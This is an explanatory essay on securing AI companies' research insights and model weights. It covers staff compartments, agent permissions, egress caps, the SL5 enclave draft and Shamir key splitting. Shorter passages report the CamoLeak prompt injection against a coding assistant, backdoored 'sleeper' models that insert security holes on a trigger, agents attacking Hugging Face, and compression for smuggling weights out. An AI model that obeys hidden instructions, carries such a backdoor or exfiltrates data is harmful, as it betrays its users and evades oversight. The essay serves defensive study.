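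Groves wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that compartments had made the project more efficient by keeping people to their own tasks. He may have been right about the factories, where the task was fixed and the staff only had to carry it out. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project, complained bitterly that compartments had delayed it. Each man had reasons to favour his own account. Their disagreement suggests that an AI company could sensibly use tight compartments for engineering it already understands and wider ones for open research questions, although work on those questions produces many of the secrets most worth stealing.

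### What AI companies are known to do

OpenAI's compartments are the best documented of any AI company's, though only through press reports. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting", which lets employees work only on projects they have specific clearance for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*. The company had also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

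SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025) attributes this to the Financial Times, which cited several unnamed people close to OpenAI. They said the acceleration began in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Tents would not have prevented such training, because anyone with an account can collect a public chatbot's answers.

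On RAND's scale, tenting looks like ISL3, with named lists and codewords, though the biometric locks come from ISL4. Nobody outside the company knows whether the tents have separate keys, what the company's administrators can read or whether anyone tests the boundaries. Those details matter more than the codenames. xAI described nearly the opposite arrangement in its complaint against Li, an engineer who had access to components across all of its technology.

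There is little public evidence of how much this burdens AI companies. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that tenting had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gave no figure. OpenAI has written that stricter security in its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but this concerned the containment of AI models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It is unknown how much of that burden would also arise from dividing staff.

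### AI agents that reach across the boundaries

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, changes and runs a company's code on an employee's behalf. It works best when it can see all the code, because a fault in one program is often caused by another. If a company gives an agent access to all ten secrets in the earlier example and lets all 1,000 staff query it, the count goes back to 10,000 person-secret pairs. The access lists still keep unauthorized staff from opening each repository directly, but an employee outside ALPINE can ask the agent to speed up a training job and receive ALPINE's method in the suggested code, even if nobody intended it.

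Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this leak among their 44 attack methods and report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about it. Outsiders can exploit it too. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak on GitHub's coding assistant. They hid instructions in text that the assistant would read, and got it to send out source code and passwords from private repositories. The assistant used only the access its user had legitimately given it.

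The study also describes a more elaborate threat, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that a model behaves normally until a trigger appears, then copies secrets to a less protected place. Anthropic researchers have shown that part of this is feasible. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The study cites no case of anyone using this method to steal insights.

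A company's options depend on how the agent obtained the secret. If the company trained the model on protected documents, their content is spread through the weights, and an access list can't control which parts of it a user draws out by querying the model. Fortune (2026) described this problem for intelligence agencies, where a model trained on enough files to be useful also contains too much sensitive information, and the right prompt may reveal any of those files. From ISL2 upwards, RAND recommends reviewing every use of sensitive insights as training data and keeping the resulting model inside the same boundary as the documents, so a model trained on ALPINE's papers would be available only within ALPINE.

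The other route is retrieval, in which the model has not learned the documents and software fetches the relevant ones when a user asks a question. The company can apply its access lists here if the software checks them before the text reaches the model. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) warns that when a single system indexes documents of several classification levels, a retrieval step that ignores those levels can turn an ordinary answer into a security incident. Instructing the model to withhold text from some users is much weaker protection than never giving it the text, because a clever prompt can override the instruction.

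An agent should have the permissions of the person it is working for and no others. In a group chat, it should read only what every member of the group may read. It also needs a separate memory for each compartment, so that it doesn't carry information from one to another. An agent that runs overnight with no particular user needs its own entry on the authorization list, with a responsible owner and an expiry date. For the most sensitive work, ISL4 rules out coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers.

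OpenAI did something similar in its research clusters after the Hugging Face attack. It paused its most advanced models wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, restored a more limited way to run code, and then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Staff had to justify each agent's access again, much as a compartment's owner reviews the list of people with access.

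These restrictions make agents less useful. An agent confined to SUMMIT cannot trace a fault into ALPINE's code and has to send a question across the boundary, as Dr Chen does. A company could place a second agent inside ALPINE to write the summaries, which would cut the wait from days to minutes. But that agent would then decide what leaves the compartment, and hidden instructions could manipulate it. It would also answer hundreds of questions in the time a person takes to answer one. For secrets important enough to have a separate key, a human member of the compartment should probably still read each answer before it goes out.

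## Keeping weights in few places and limiting what can leave

A researcher can remember a training recipe and take it to her next job, but nobody can memorise the weights of a large model, which exist only as files. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) said the weights of the leading models took up terabytes (TB, or trillions of bytes) and expected them to grow. A company can therefore decide which machines hold the weights, count the copies and work out how long it would take to transfer a copy out.

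Fewer people need a model's weights than need the know-how behind it. Researchers and engineers have to know its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, to improve it or make it run faster. Most of them use the weights only by running the model and never have to open the file. A thief who gets the file avoids the cost of training, which estimates cited by RAND put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the stolen model then costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

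### Counting the copies

The company starts with an inventory, because one model usually produces many files. These include checkpoints (snapshots saved during training so that a crashed run can resume), backups, compressed versions that are cheaper to serve, variants with extra training, copies on the servers that answer customers, and anything researchers have downloaded. A checkpoint from the last days of training is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. Each file needs an entry with its location, owner, deletion date and the accounts that can read it.

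Suppose the inventory lists 100 files: one master, two backups, 40 checkpoints, 50 serving copies and seven copies on researchers' laptops and workstations. The company deletes the seven and all but four of the checkpoints, which leaves 57. If a mistake such as a wrong permission has a 0.2% chance of exposing each copy in a given year (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one exposure falls from 18% to 11%. It doesn't fall further because customers need the 50 serving copies. For those, the company has to cut the number of people who can read the file.

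Checkpoints are easy to forget because they are by-products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. It also recommends hardening access to servers' management controllers, the small built-in computers that let an administrator operate a machine remotely.

Copies held by other companies also belong in the inventory. In October 2023, OpenAI said it gave the weights of unreleased models only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Other outsiders got access through an API, an online interface that accepts a question and returns the model's answer. The people who leaked Meta's and Mistral's models could not have posted the weights if they had only had API access.

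### Working without the file

Researchers inside the company can work in much the same way. They send requests to a server that holds the weights and runs the model, and it returns only the results. For a benchmark test, researchers only need to send the model text and read its replies. To fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, a researcher uploads the data and gets back the name of a new model. She can query the new model, but its weights stay on the server. RAND calls these copy-resistant interfaces and judges that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights.

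Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to do when little data can leave. Its researchers record the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 such numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces 2 MB per token. The records for 500,000 tokens, about a few novels' worth of text, would fill a terabyte. The analysis therefore has to run where the weights are kept, and only a chart or a table should leave.

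If the interface accepts any program, it doesn't protect the weights, because a researcher could submit one that reads the weight file and returns its contents. The company can offer a fixed menu of operations or review each program before it runs. The menu is safer, but it blocks experiments that need other operations. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes building the menu into hardware. Its "secure weight module" would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device, with no general-purpose software and only a minimal set of permitted requests.

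### Two people for every export

Sometimes a file really does have to move, for instance to a new data centre. Under two-person control, one employee can't move it alone. A sound procedure looks roughly like this:

- The requester names the exact file, the destination and the reason.
- The system passes the request to a second authorised person outside the requester's team, who confirms it with a security key of their own.
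- The system checks that the file matches the one in the request, opens the route for a few hours and closes it automatically.
- A log that neither person can edit records every step.

Anthropic described a similar control in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that any employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. This gives the employee temporary permission. The rule is broader than one for exports because it covers any kind of access.

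Anthropic did not claim that its two-party system would stop its most trusted staff. It defined a "basic" insider as someone without access to the systems that process weights, and a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has such access or can request it for a limited time. The new standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Everybody who could use the two-party system to reach the weights was therefore a sophisticated insider and outside the standard's scope. The system still hinders them, but in 2025 the company was promising protection against outsiders and against staff who could not get access to the weights.

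### The arithmetic of a slow connection

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) states the principle that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. Because a cap doesn't have to recognise what is being sent, it avoids the weakness that let Ding get past Google's filter.

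A 1 TB file has 8 trillion bits, so it takes about 2.2 hours to leave at 1 Gbit/s (a billion bits a second) and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

A cap of 1 Mbit/s on outgoing data might be enough for a research network, but it is too low for a public service. A service that sends its customers a million tokens a second at four bytes each emits 32 Mbit/s, so any lower cap would cut customers off. At that rate, 1 TB leaves in about 2.9 days. A thief could hardly take the whole stream unnoticed, and with a hundredth of it the theft would take 289 days. Even so, a model loses much of the protection of a cap when the company moves it from a research network to public servers. Researchers are also working on checks that a server's outputs are genuine, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) acknowledges that its method is not enough on its own, and *Anytime-valid detection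 of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that such checks limit leakage without eliminating it.

These times also assume that the file leaves at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can shrink it much further than companies do for their own use, because the thief can repair the damage afterwards with a little extra training. They report compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights 16-fold while losing only 1.6% in accuracy on a broad knowledge test, though going from the usual 16 bits per weight to the 1.15 bits they reached is closer to 14-fold. They suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights, but they based that figure on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not show that a model compressed that far still works.

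| Cap on outgoing data | 1 TB at full size | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 160-fold (unproven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days | 4.3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 16 kbit/s | 16 years | 1 year | 36 days |

Some companies already store their models at half or a quarter of the original size, so a thief would gain less by compressing them further. But it would be unwise to set a cap on outgoing data that assumes the file can't shrink any more.

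A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. In Brown and colleagues' model, the theft fails if anyone detects it before the last piece is out, and the chance of detection is the same every day. If that chance is 2% (again an invented figure), a theft lasting 93 days succeeds 15% of the time and one lasting 5.8 days succeeds 89% of the time. Without monitoring, a cap only delays the loss, although an AI model that takes a year to copy may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

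A company can also choose how long a theft should take and calculate the limit on outgoing data from that. To make stealing 1 TB take a year even if the thief compresses it 16-fold, the company has to limit outgoing data to about 16 kbit/s. At four bytes per token, that is 500 tokens a second, enough for ten people each reading answers at 50 tokens a second. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers could not work under that limit.

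Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, offer a partial solution that relies on text compressing better than weights do. They used a language model's next-token predictions to compress chatbot conversations losslessly to about a tenth of their size, or about 1.7 bits per token by their count. The 16 kbit/s link could then carry about 9,400 tokens a second. The public service in the example would need only 1.7 Mbit/s, and at that cap 1 TB would take 54 days to leave instead of 2.9. If the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the time falls to 3.4 days, which roughly cancels the gain. The method is also fragile, because the machine outside the boundary has to reproduce the predictions of the machine inside exactly, and small numerical differences between chips can make the text unreadable.

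They also tested a far tighter limit, where a strong model sends only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model outside the boundary. On the easier benchmarks, ten such answers (ten bits) let the weaker model solve 23% to 72% of the problems it had failed but a stronger model had solved. On harder benchmarks the range was 7% to 38%. Much of this gain came from the weaker model checking its own work. On a set of school maths problems, it recovered 23% with the strong model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. The strong model had also seen the correct solutions before it replied, which it could not do in real use. For now the method is experimental and can't replace an ordinary service.

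Capping outbound data does not protect small secrets, because a 20-page description of a training method takes up about 60 kB as plain text and passes through a 1 Mbit/s link in half a second.

Anthropic's 2025 report is the most detailed public statement by a developer that it uses egress limits. The company called its bandwidth controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures, and gave no figure for the cap. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its systems would struggle to get the weights out before being detected. It also reported a side benefit: staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems before they could limit it. The company still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, which can matter more than the cap itself because a thief needs only one unrestricted machine.

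### The weight enclave

The most complete design for such a boundary comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. SL5 is the highest of the five security levels that RAND's 2024 study set out for model weights, and ISL5 is its counterpart for research insights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The document, a preliminary version 0.1 from March 2026, covers only what a company must begin years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, with the caveat that this does not imply endorsement.

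The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to any outside network, and most research takes place there. Inside it are the weight enclaves, which are used to train, run, fine-tune and study the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit in a single facility and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the rate of outgoing data. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The cap is supposed to hold even when every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the theft. Thiergart and colleagues give no number and leave each company to calibrate the cap to the size of its models. The cap depends on their stated assumption that the weights are much larger than the results people need to get out.

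They suggest staying under the cap by removing a model's written-out reasoning before the answer leaves, or by combining many results into one. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning, removing it lets ten times as many answers through. A model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the outer network would carry out.

Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave. This rules out interactive coding, where a researcher runs a line, looks at the result and then writes the next. Much machine-learning research is done this way. The outer network allows unreviewed experiments in confined environments, but without direct access to the protected weights.

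The outer network may span several sites, for example a data centre and an office in San Francisco. Thiergart and colleagues want at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on every link between sites. An attacker who knows a flaw in one device would still have to break the other. If each device had a 1% chance of hiding a usable flaw and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 1 in 10,000. The chance would be higher if both suppliers used the same faulty component.

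The draft avoids the problem of serving models to the public, because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts. Its main use case is a company that is close to automating its own AI research and uses its models internally. But the network rules out the usual way of training across distant data centres, which requires the sites to exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying the updates between sites on disks once a day, but admit that such training may be infeasible.

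RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for serving finished models to users, with links that physically pass data in only one direction. RAND says they can be built today with proven technology, but their software is fixed, and connectivity and physical access are restricted. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This leaves out the mass market, which has most of the copies that serve users.

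Standards bodies have begun to take an interest. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop on data-centre security at NIST (2026), the US standards institute, listed a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for the third security level and a framework from CAISI, the government's AI standards centre. The third level is the nearer goal for most companies, but they would have to adapt SL5's measures to it with care. A developer that copied only the bandwidth cap would still have unreviewed code running next to its weights.

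### What an insider can still do

Anyone who can change a software cap can raise it. Raising it from 1 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s for one night is more than enough to send out 1 TB, and if the thief then restores the setting, a monthly review won't detect the change. This is the best argument for a hardware limit. If the link physically can't go faster, the thief has to replace equipment in a room where, under the SL5 draft, two authorised people must always be present. A company with a software cap can require two approvals for every change and have a different team run a second meter on the same line. A 1 Mbit/s link carries at most 10.8 GB a day, so a reading of 20 GB would show that somebody had tampered with it. The company should also regularly try to send out a large harmless file by every route it can think of, because an insider may have added a cable that bypasses the cap.

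Two approvers can collude. Suppose 20 people can approve exports and two of them are thieves. If one thief requests an export and can choose the second approver, they will succeed at the first attempt. If the system picks one of the other 19 at random, the chance that it picks the accomplice is 1 in 19, or about 5%. Thiergart and colleagues build on a US government control that suggests rotating approval duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and they require at least one approver from the most thoroughly vetted group for any operation on weights. They also doubt that private companies can vet people well enough against a foreign state. Even with random selection, a thief whose requests all look legitimate will eventually get the accomplice as approver, on average at the nineteenth request, so exports have to be rare enough for someone to review the whole series.

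Approving requests out of habit is probably a bigger danger than collusion. If an honest approver accepts one bad request in ten without reading it, the thief's chance of getting a request past a random approver rises from 5% to about 15%, and two-thirds of that comes from inattention. Approvers who see thirty routine requests a day will do worse. The best remedy is fewer requests, which is another reason to give researchers an interface that makes most exports unnecessary. The security team can also plant false requests. If it plants 20 a year, an approver who accepts one in ten has an 88% chance of being caught at least once.

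The last route is to carry the data out on a disk, bypassing the network. Brown and colleagues leave this out of their calculations by assuming the attacker cannot plug in a USB drive. An employee who walks out with a 20 TB disk in ten minutes has moved data at about 270 Gbit/s, and limits on network bandwidth don't prevent this. The usual precautions are to disable the ports on servers, search people at the exit, and shred broken disks on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer. Under the SL5 draft, someone from the most thoroughly vetted group must escort visitors and maintenance staff at all times.

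Some of this traffic comes from the draft's own plan to send large transfers on disks. A courier who brings 1 TB a day from one enclave to another carries as much as a 93 Mbit/s connection, so the company has to guard the courier's route as strictly as the cable. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key. But a typical key is only 32 bytes, short enough to pass through any cap or to copy onto a slip of paper, and an administrator who can get both the key and the disk can read the data without anyone's approval.

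## Splitting an encryption key among several holders

A company can keep any one administrator from obtaining both an encrypted disk and its key by making sure that no single person has the key. It encrypts the weights, splits the key into n shares, gives each share to a different holder and destroys the original key. In a k-of-n scheme, any k shares restore the key, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Setting k = 2 creates two-person control that relies on mathematics rather than on a permission setting that somebody could change.

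For an archived model and a 3-of-5 split, the procedure looks roughly like this:

- A computer with no network connection generates a random 256-bit key and encrypts the weight file with a standard cipher such as AES-256.
- The computer splits the key into five shares and writes each one to its own smart card.
- Three holders restore the key from their cards and decrypt a test file. A second group repeats the test, so that every card gets used.
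- Staff wipe the computer, and the holders take their cards to different places.
- The encrypted file goes into ordinary storage, with as many backups as the company likes.

Each share is as large as the secret it came from, so five shares of a 32-byte key total 160 bytes, while five shares of a 1 TB weight file would total 5 TB (though splitting the file has other uses). Splitting the key suits things that people rarely open, such as old checkpoints, backups and disks in transit. It suits code less well because engineers read and change code all day, so for code, a company can realistically split the keys to its backups and little else.

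### Shamir's scheme

Suppose eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open but each of the other six can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from this puzzle and replaces the locks with a polynomial. George Blakley published a different scheme the same year, using planes that meet at a single point. Shamir credited it and called it somewhat less efficient.

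Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. In general, k points with different x-values determine exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or lower. To share a secret, the dealer (the person or machine that does the splitting) makes it the constant term of a polynomial and picks the other k − 1 coefficients at random. Holder 1 gets the polynomial's value at x = 1, holder 2 gets its value at x = 2, and so on. The secret is the value at x = 0, which no holder receives.

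A small example from Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is 13, the threshold is three, and the polynomial is

f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x² (mod 17)

At x = 1 this gives 25, which leaves a remainder of 8. The next four values are 41, 61, 85 and 113, which leave 7, 10, 0 and 11. These five remainders are the holders' shares, and the share of 0 is as valid as the others.

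To recover the secret, three holders multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weight for holder i is the product of xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other holders j who take part. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

3·8 − 3·7 + 1·10 = 13

Holders 1, 3 and 5 would use the weights 15/8, −5/4 and 3/8. Modulo 17, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 15, because 8·15 = 120 leaves a remainder of 1. The weights become 4, 3 and 11. The weighted sum is 4·8 + 3·10 + 11·11 = 183, which again leaves a remainder of 13.

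If holders 1 and 2 conspire without a third, they know that the secret is 3·8 − 3·7 + y = 3 + y, where y is holder 3's share. But y is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret is too. Their two shares tell them nothing about the secret, and more computing power won't help. This is a stronger guarantee than most cryptography offers, because it doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

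Handing out remainders instead of ordinary values helps hide the secret. If holders 1 and 2 had received the ordinary values 25 and 41, and knew that all the coefficients were whole numbers from 0 to 16, they could work out that the secret was 9, 11, 13 or 15. The coefficients must also be random. If holder 1 could predict the 10 and the 2, perhaps because of a faulty random-number generator, subtracting them from the share of 8 would give −4, which is equivalent to the secret, 13, modulo 17. Even a rule that the last coefficient must not be zero would leak a little, because holders 1 and 2 could then rule out 9 as the secret. Real systems use far larger numbers, or split the key into blocks, but the procedure is the same.

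### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold, k, makes theft harder but lockouts more likely. Suppose there are five holders, each with a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unreachable when the company needs the key. Both figures are invented, and all these events are assumed for now to be independent. A theft needs k corrupt holders, and a lockout happens when fewer than k can be reached.

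| Shares needed (k) | Theft | Lockout | Lockout if corrupt holders also refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% | 0.006% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 54% |

The last column is there because a corrupt holder can do harm by withholding a share as well as by selling it.

The best row depends on how much harm each failure would do. Going from k = 2 to k = 3 cuts the chance of theft by 2.1 percentage points and adds 0.8 points of lockout, so it is worthwhile unless a lockout would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a theft. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 cuts theft by only another 0.11 points and adds 7.3 points of lockout, so it is worthwhile only if a theft would do more than about 65 times as much harm as a lockout. That might be true for model weights. If a theft would cost $100 million and a lockout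 only means waiting two days for somebody to come back from holiday, four of five is a sensible choice. It is a poor choice if the archive holds the only copy and the missing cards are gone for good.

Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, which gives 3-of-5 or 4-of-7. The owner can then lose k − 1 shares and still recover the key, while a thief who steals k − 1 of the remaining shares cannot. With the same invented figures, 4-of-7 has a 0.02% chance of theft and a 0.3% chance of lockout, both lower than for 3-of-5. He also noted that important people can get several shares. If a company's president holds three, a vice-president two and everyone else one, a threshold of three lets the president act alone. That may be convenient for signing cheques, but the key to model weights is split so that no one person can recover it.

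A 2025 election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, shows the risk of setting k = n. The IACR used Helios, an online voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and decrypting the result required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. Two trustees supplied their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his, so nobody could read the result. The IACR voided the election, announced a new one from 21 November to 20 December, and adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees, as Turner reported in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (2025). Yung resigned as trustee.

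The new rule lets any two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader pointed this out in a comment on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), and another suggested 3-of-5 instead. I think the second reader was right on the arithmetic alone. With the figures above, 2-of-3 has a 0.7% chance of theft and a 2.8% chance of lockout, and 3-of-5 lowers both. It prevents any two trustees from colluding successfully and survives the loss of two shares, but it requires finding two more trustees.

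### When one cause reaches several holders

The table assumes that the holders fail independently, and this is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If there is also a 1% chance of a single event that exposes every share at once, such as a flaw in the smart cards all the holders use, the chance of theft becomes 3.2% for k = 2, 1.1% for k = 3 and 1.0% for k = 4. Raising the threshold from three to four, which cut the risk by a factor of nearly 40 in the table, now barely changes it.

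An employer can also have authority over several holders. If three of the five work for the developer, its chief executive can tell them to bring their cards to a meeting, and so can a thief who can forge such an instruction. A burglar can steal every share kept in one office, and a fire can destroy them. A court can order every holder in its jurisdiction to hand over a share, and may forbid them to talk about it.

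No group of holders that shares a weakness should have k shares, and the other holders must still have k shares if the whole group drops out. Such a group can therefore hold no more than the smaller of k − 1 and n − k shares. For 3-of-5, the limit is two, so the developer could hold two shares, a law firm two and an auditor one. For 2-of-5 and 4-of-5, the limit is one, so the company needs five unconnected holders. It has to check the limit separately for employers, buildings, countries and makes of hardware, because an arrangement that passes for employers can easily fail for countries.

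Several holders can also be compromised through whoever appoints them. An executive who can replace holders at will can, over a couple of years, replace three of the five with friends without breaking any rule. Replacing a holder should require the consent of k existing holders.

### Checking and refreshing the shares

In Shamir's basic scheme, the holders have to trust the dealer. A careless or dishonest dealer could give holder 2 a wrong number, and nobody would notice until they needed the key. In 1987 the cryptographer Paul Feldman published a way for holders to check their shares without revealing them. The dealer disguises each coefficient by using it as the exponent of a fixed number, then publishes the result.

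In the example, the fixed number can be 8, with remainders taken modulo 103, because the powers of 8 then repeat every 17 steps. The dealer publishes the remainders of 8¹³, 8¹⁰ and 8², which are 30, 93 and 64. Holder 2 evaluates the polynomial in the exponent at x = 2 by computing 30 · 93² · 64⁴, which leaves a remainder of 72. The holder's own share is 7, and 8⁷ also leaves 72, so the share is genuine. A false share of 6 would have given 9.

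With numbers this small, anybody could undo the disguise by trying all 17 exponents. No known method can do so in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, but a large quantum computer could. Secret-sharing alone protects the key against any amount of computing power, so adding Feldman's check weakens that guarantee by making it depend on the difficulty of this problem. A later variant by Torben Pedersen keeps the key perfectly hidden even from somebody who solved the problem, though that person could cheat on the check.

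Holders can also create the shares without a dealer. Each holder generates a random polynomial, gives every other holder a point on it, and adds up the points received. The sums are shares of a key that nobody chose and that has never existed in one place.

Shares also grow less safe with age, because a thief can collect them one at a time. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen in any year, the chance that a thief has three of the five after five years is about 8%. Shamir proposed changing the shares without changing the secret, by switching to a new polynomial with the same constant term. In the example, the holders can add the values of 4x + 5x², which is 0 at x = 0, to their shares. The shares become 0, 1, 16, 11 and 3, and the first three still give 3·0 − 3·1 + 16 = 13. A thief who has the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and the new share of holder 3 gets 3·8 − 3·7 + 16 = 19, which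 leaves 2 instead of 13. If the holders do this every year, the five-year risk falls from 8% to about 0.6%.

Refreshing shares helps only if holders destroy their old ones, because three old shares still restore the key. It also doesn't protect against a corrupt holder, who receives a new share like everyone else. It is most useful when a holder leaves, because the departing holder's share won't work with the new ones. In a 1995 paper, Amir Herzberg and three colleagues worked out how holders can refresh shares among themselves, without a dealer.

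### Using the key without assembling it

Shamir imagined a company whose executives each carry a magnetic card holding a share of the company's signature key. A signing machine reads three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs a cheque and destroys the copy. He noted that the machine holds no secrets between uses and needs no protection against inspection. But it holds the whole key during use, so someone who has tampered with it beforehand can keep a copy and later use the key without any of the cardholders.

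Threshold cryptography closes this gap by letting the holders use the key jointly while it stays in pieces. The company encrypts each weight file with its own data key, and then locks the data key with a public key whose private half the holders share. To unlock it, somebody sends the holders a number c from the locked package. The private key is 13 in the example, so they need c¹³. Holders 1, 2 and 3 return c⁸, c⁷ and c¹⁰, and a computer combines them with the usual weights:

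(c⁸)³ · (c⁷)⁻³ · c¹⁰ = c²⁴⁻²¹⁺¹⁰ = c¹³

This unlocks one data key. The private key never existed on any machine, and a thief who watched the whole process would get one file and still need the holders to unlock the next. Each holder can also review the request and refuse it, which isn't possible once a card is in somebody else's machine.

The common versions of this method rely on problems that a quantum computer could solve. The replacements, mostly based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are less convenient. Valerio Cini, Russell Lai and Ivy Woo wrote in an abstract listed by IACR (2025) that existing lattice-based schemes for threshold decryption each have at least one serious drawback, such as very large messages from each holder or a security proof that covers only weaker attackers.

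In November 2026, Anthropic published theoretical papers on a new way to attack certain lattice problems. A review group of cryptographers found no current threat to the US standards that use lattices. It recommended continuing the move to those standards, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the transition.

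For a developer with a split key, the most immediate danger is that someone intercepts the shares in transit. The US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). If the dealer sends five shares over the internet under the same kind of public-key encryption, an eavesdropper who records the traffic can read all five once that encryption is broken, whatever the threshold. Handing over the shares in person on smart cards avoids the problem, and for five holders it costs a few train tickets or flights.

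### Hardware modules and recorded ceremonies

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it without revealing it. An owner can add a k-of-n rule, so that the HSM works only after k of the n holders have inserted their cards. The cards only authorise the key's use, and the key stays inside the device, so somebody who copies files from the computer next to it doesn't get the key. Somebody could still use valid cards to make the HSM decrypt the wrong thing. If the only HSM breaks, the key is lost, so owners keep several HSMs or a split backup of the key.

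The best public example of this is the key that protects the internet's root zone. The root zone is the top level of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the answers. ICANN coordinates the system, and its *Inside the Room* explains that the key at the top of the chain, called the key signing key, signs a second key, which signs the root zone's data.

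ICANN's staff use this key only alongside Trusted Community Representatives, who are independent security experts from around the world, at ceremonies held about four times a year. External auditors and staff from Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, also attend, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Verisign prepares the file of keys to be signed a month or two ahead, so what the key will sign is decided before the ceremony.

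The ceremony of 12 August 2026 took place in El Segundo, California, and was scheduled for four hours, with the next day in reserve. The records that ICANN published afterwards, listed in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), include the script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three audit cameras, the signing computer's operating system with a fingerprint for verifying it, and logs from the computer and the HSM. The participants also retired two HSMs, and a certificate documents the destruction of their critical parts. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) records that a second site in Culpeper, Virginia, had retired two of its own in April.

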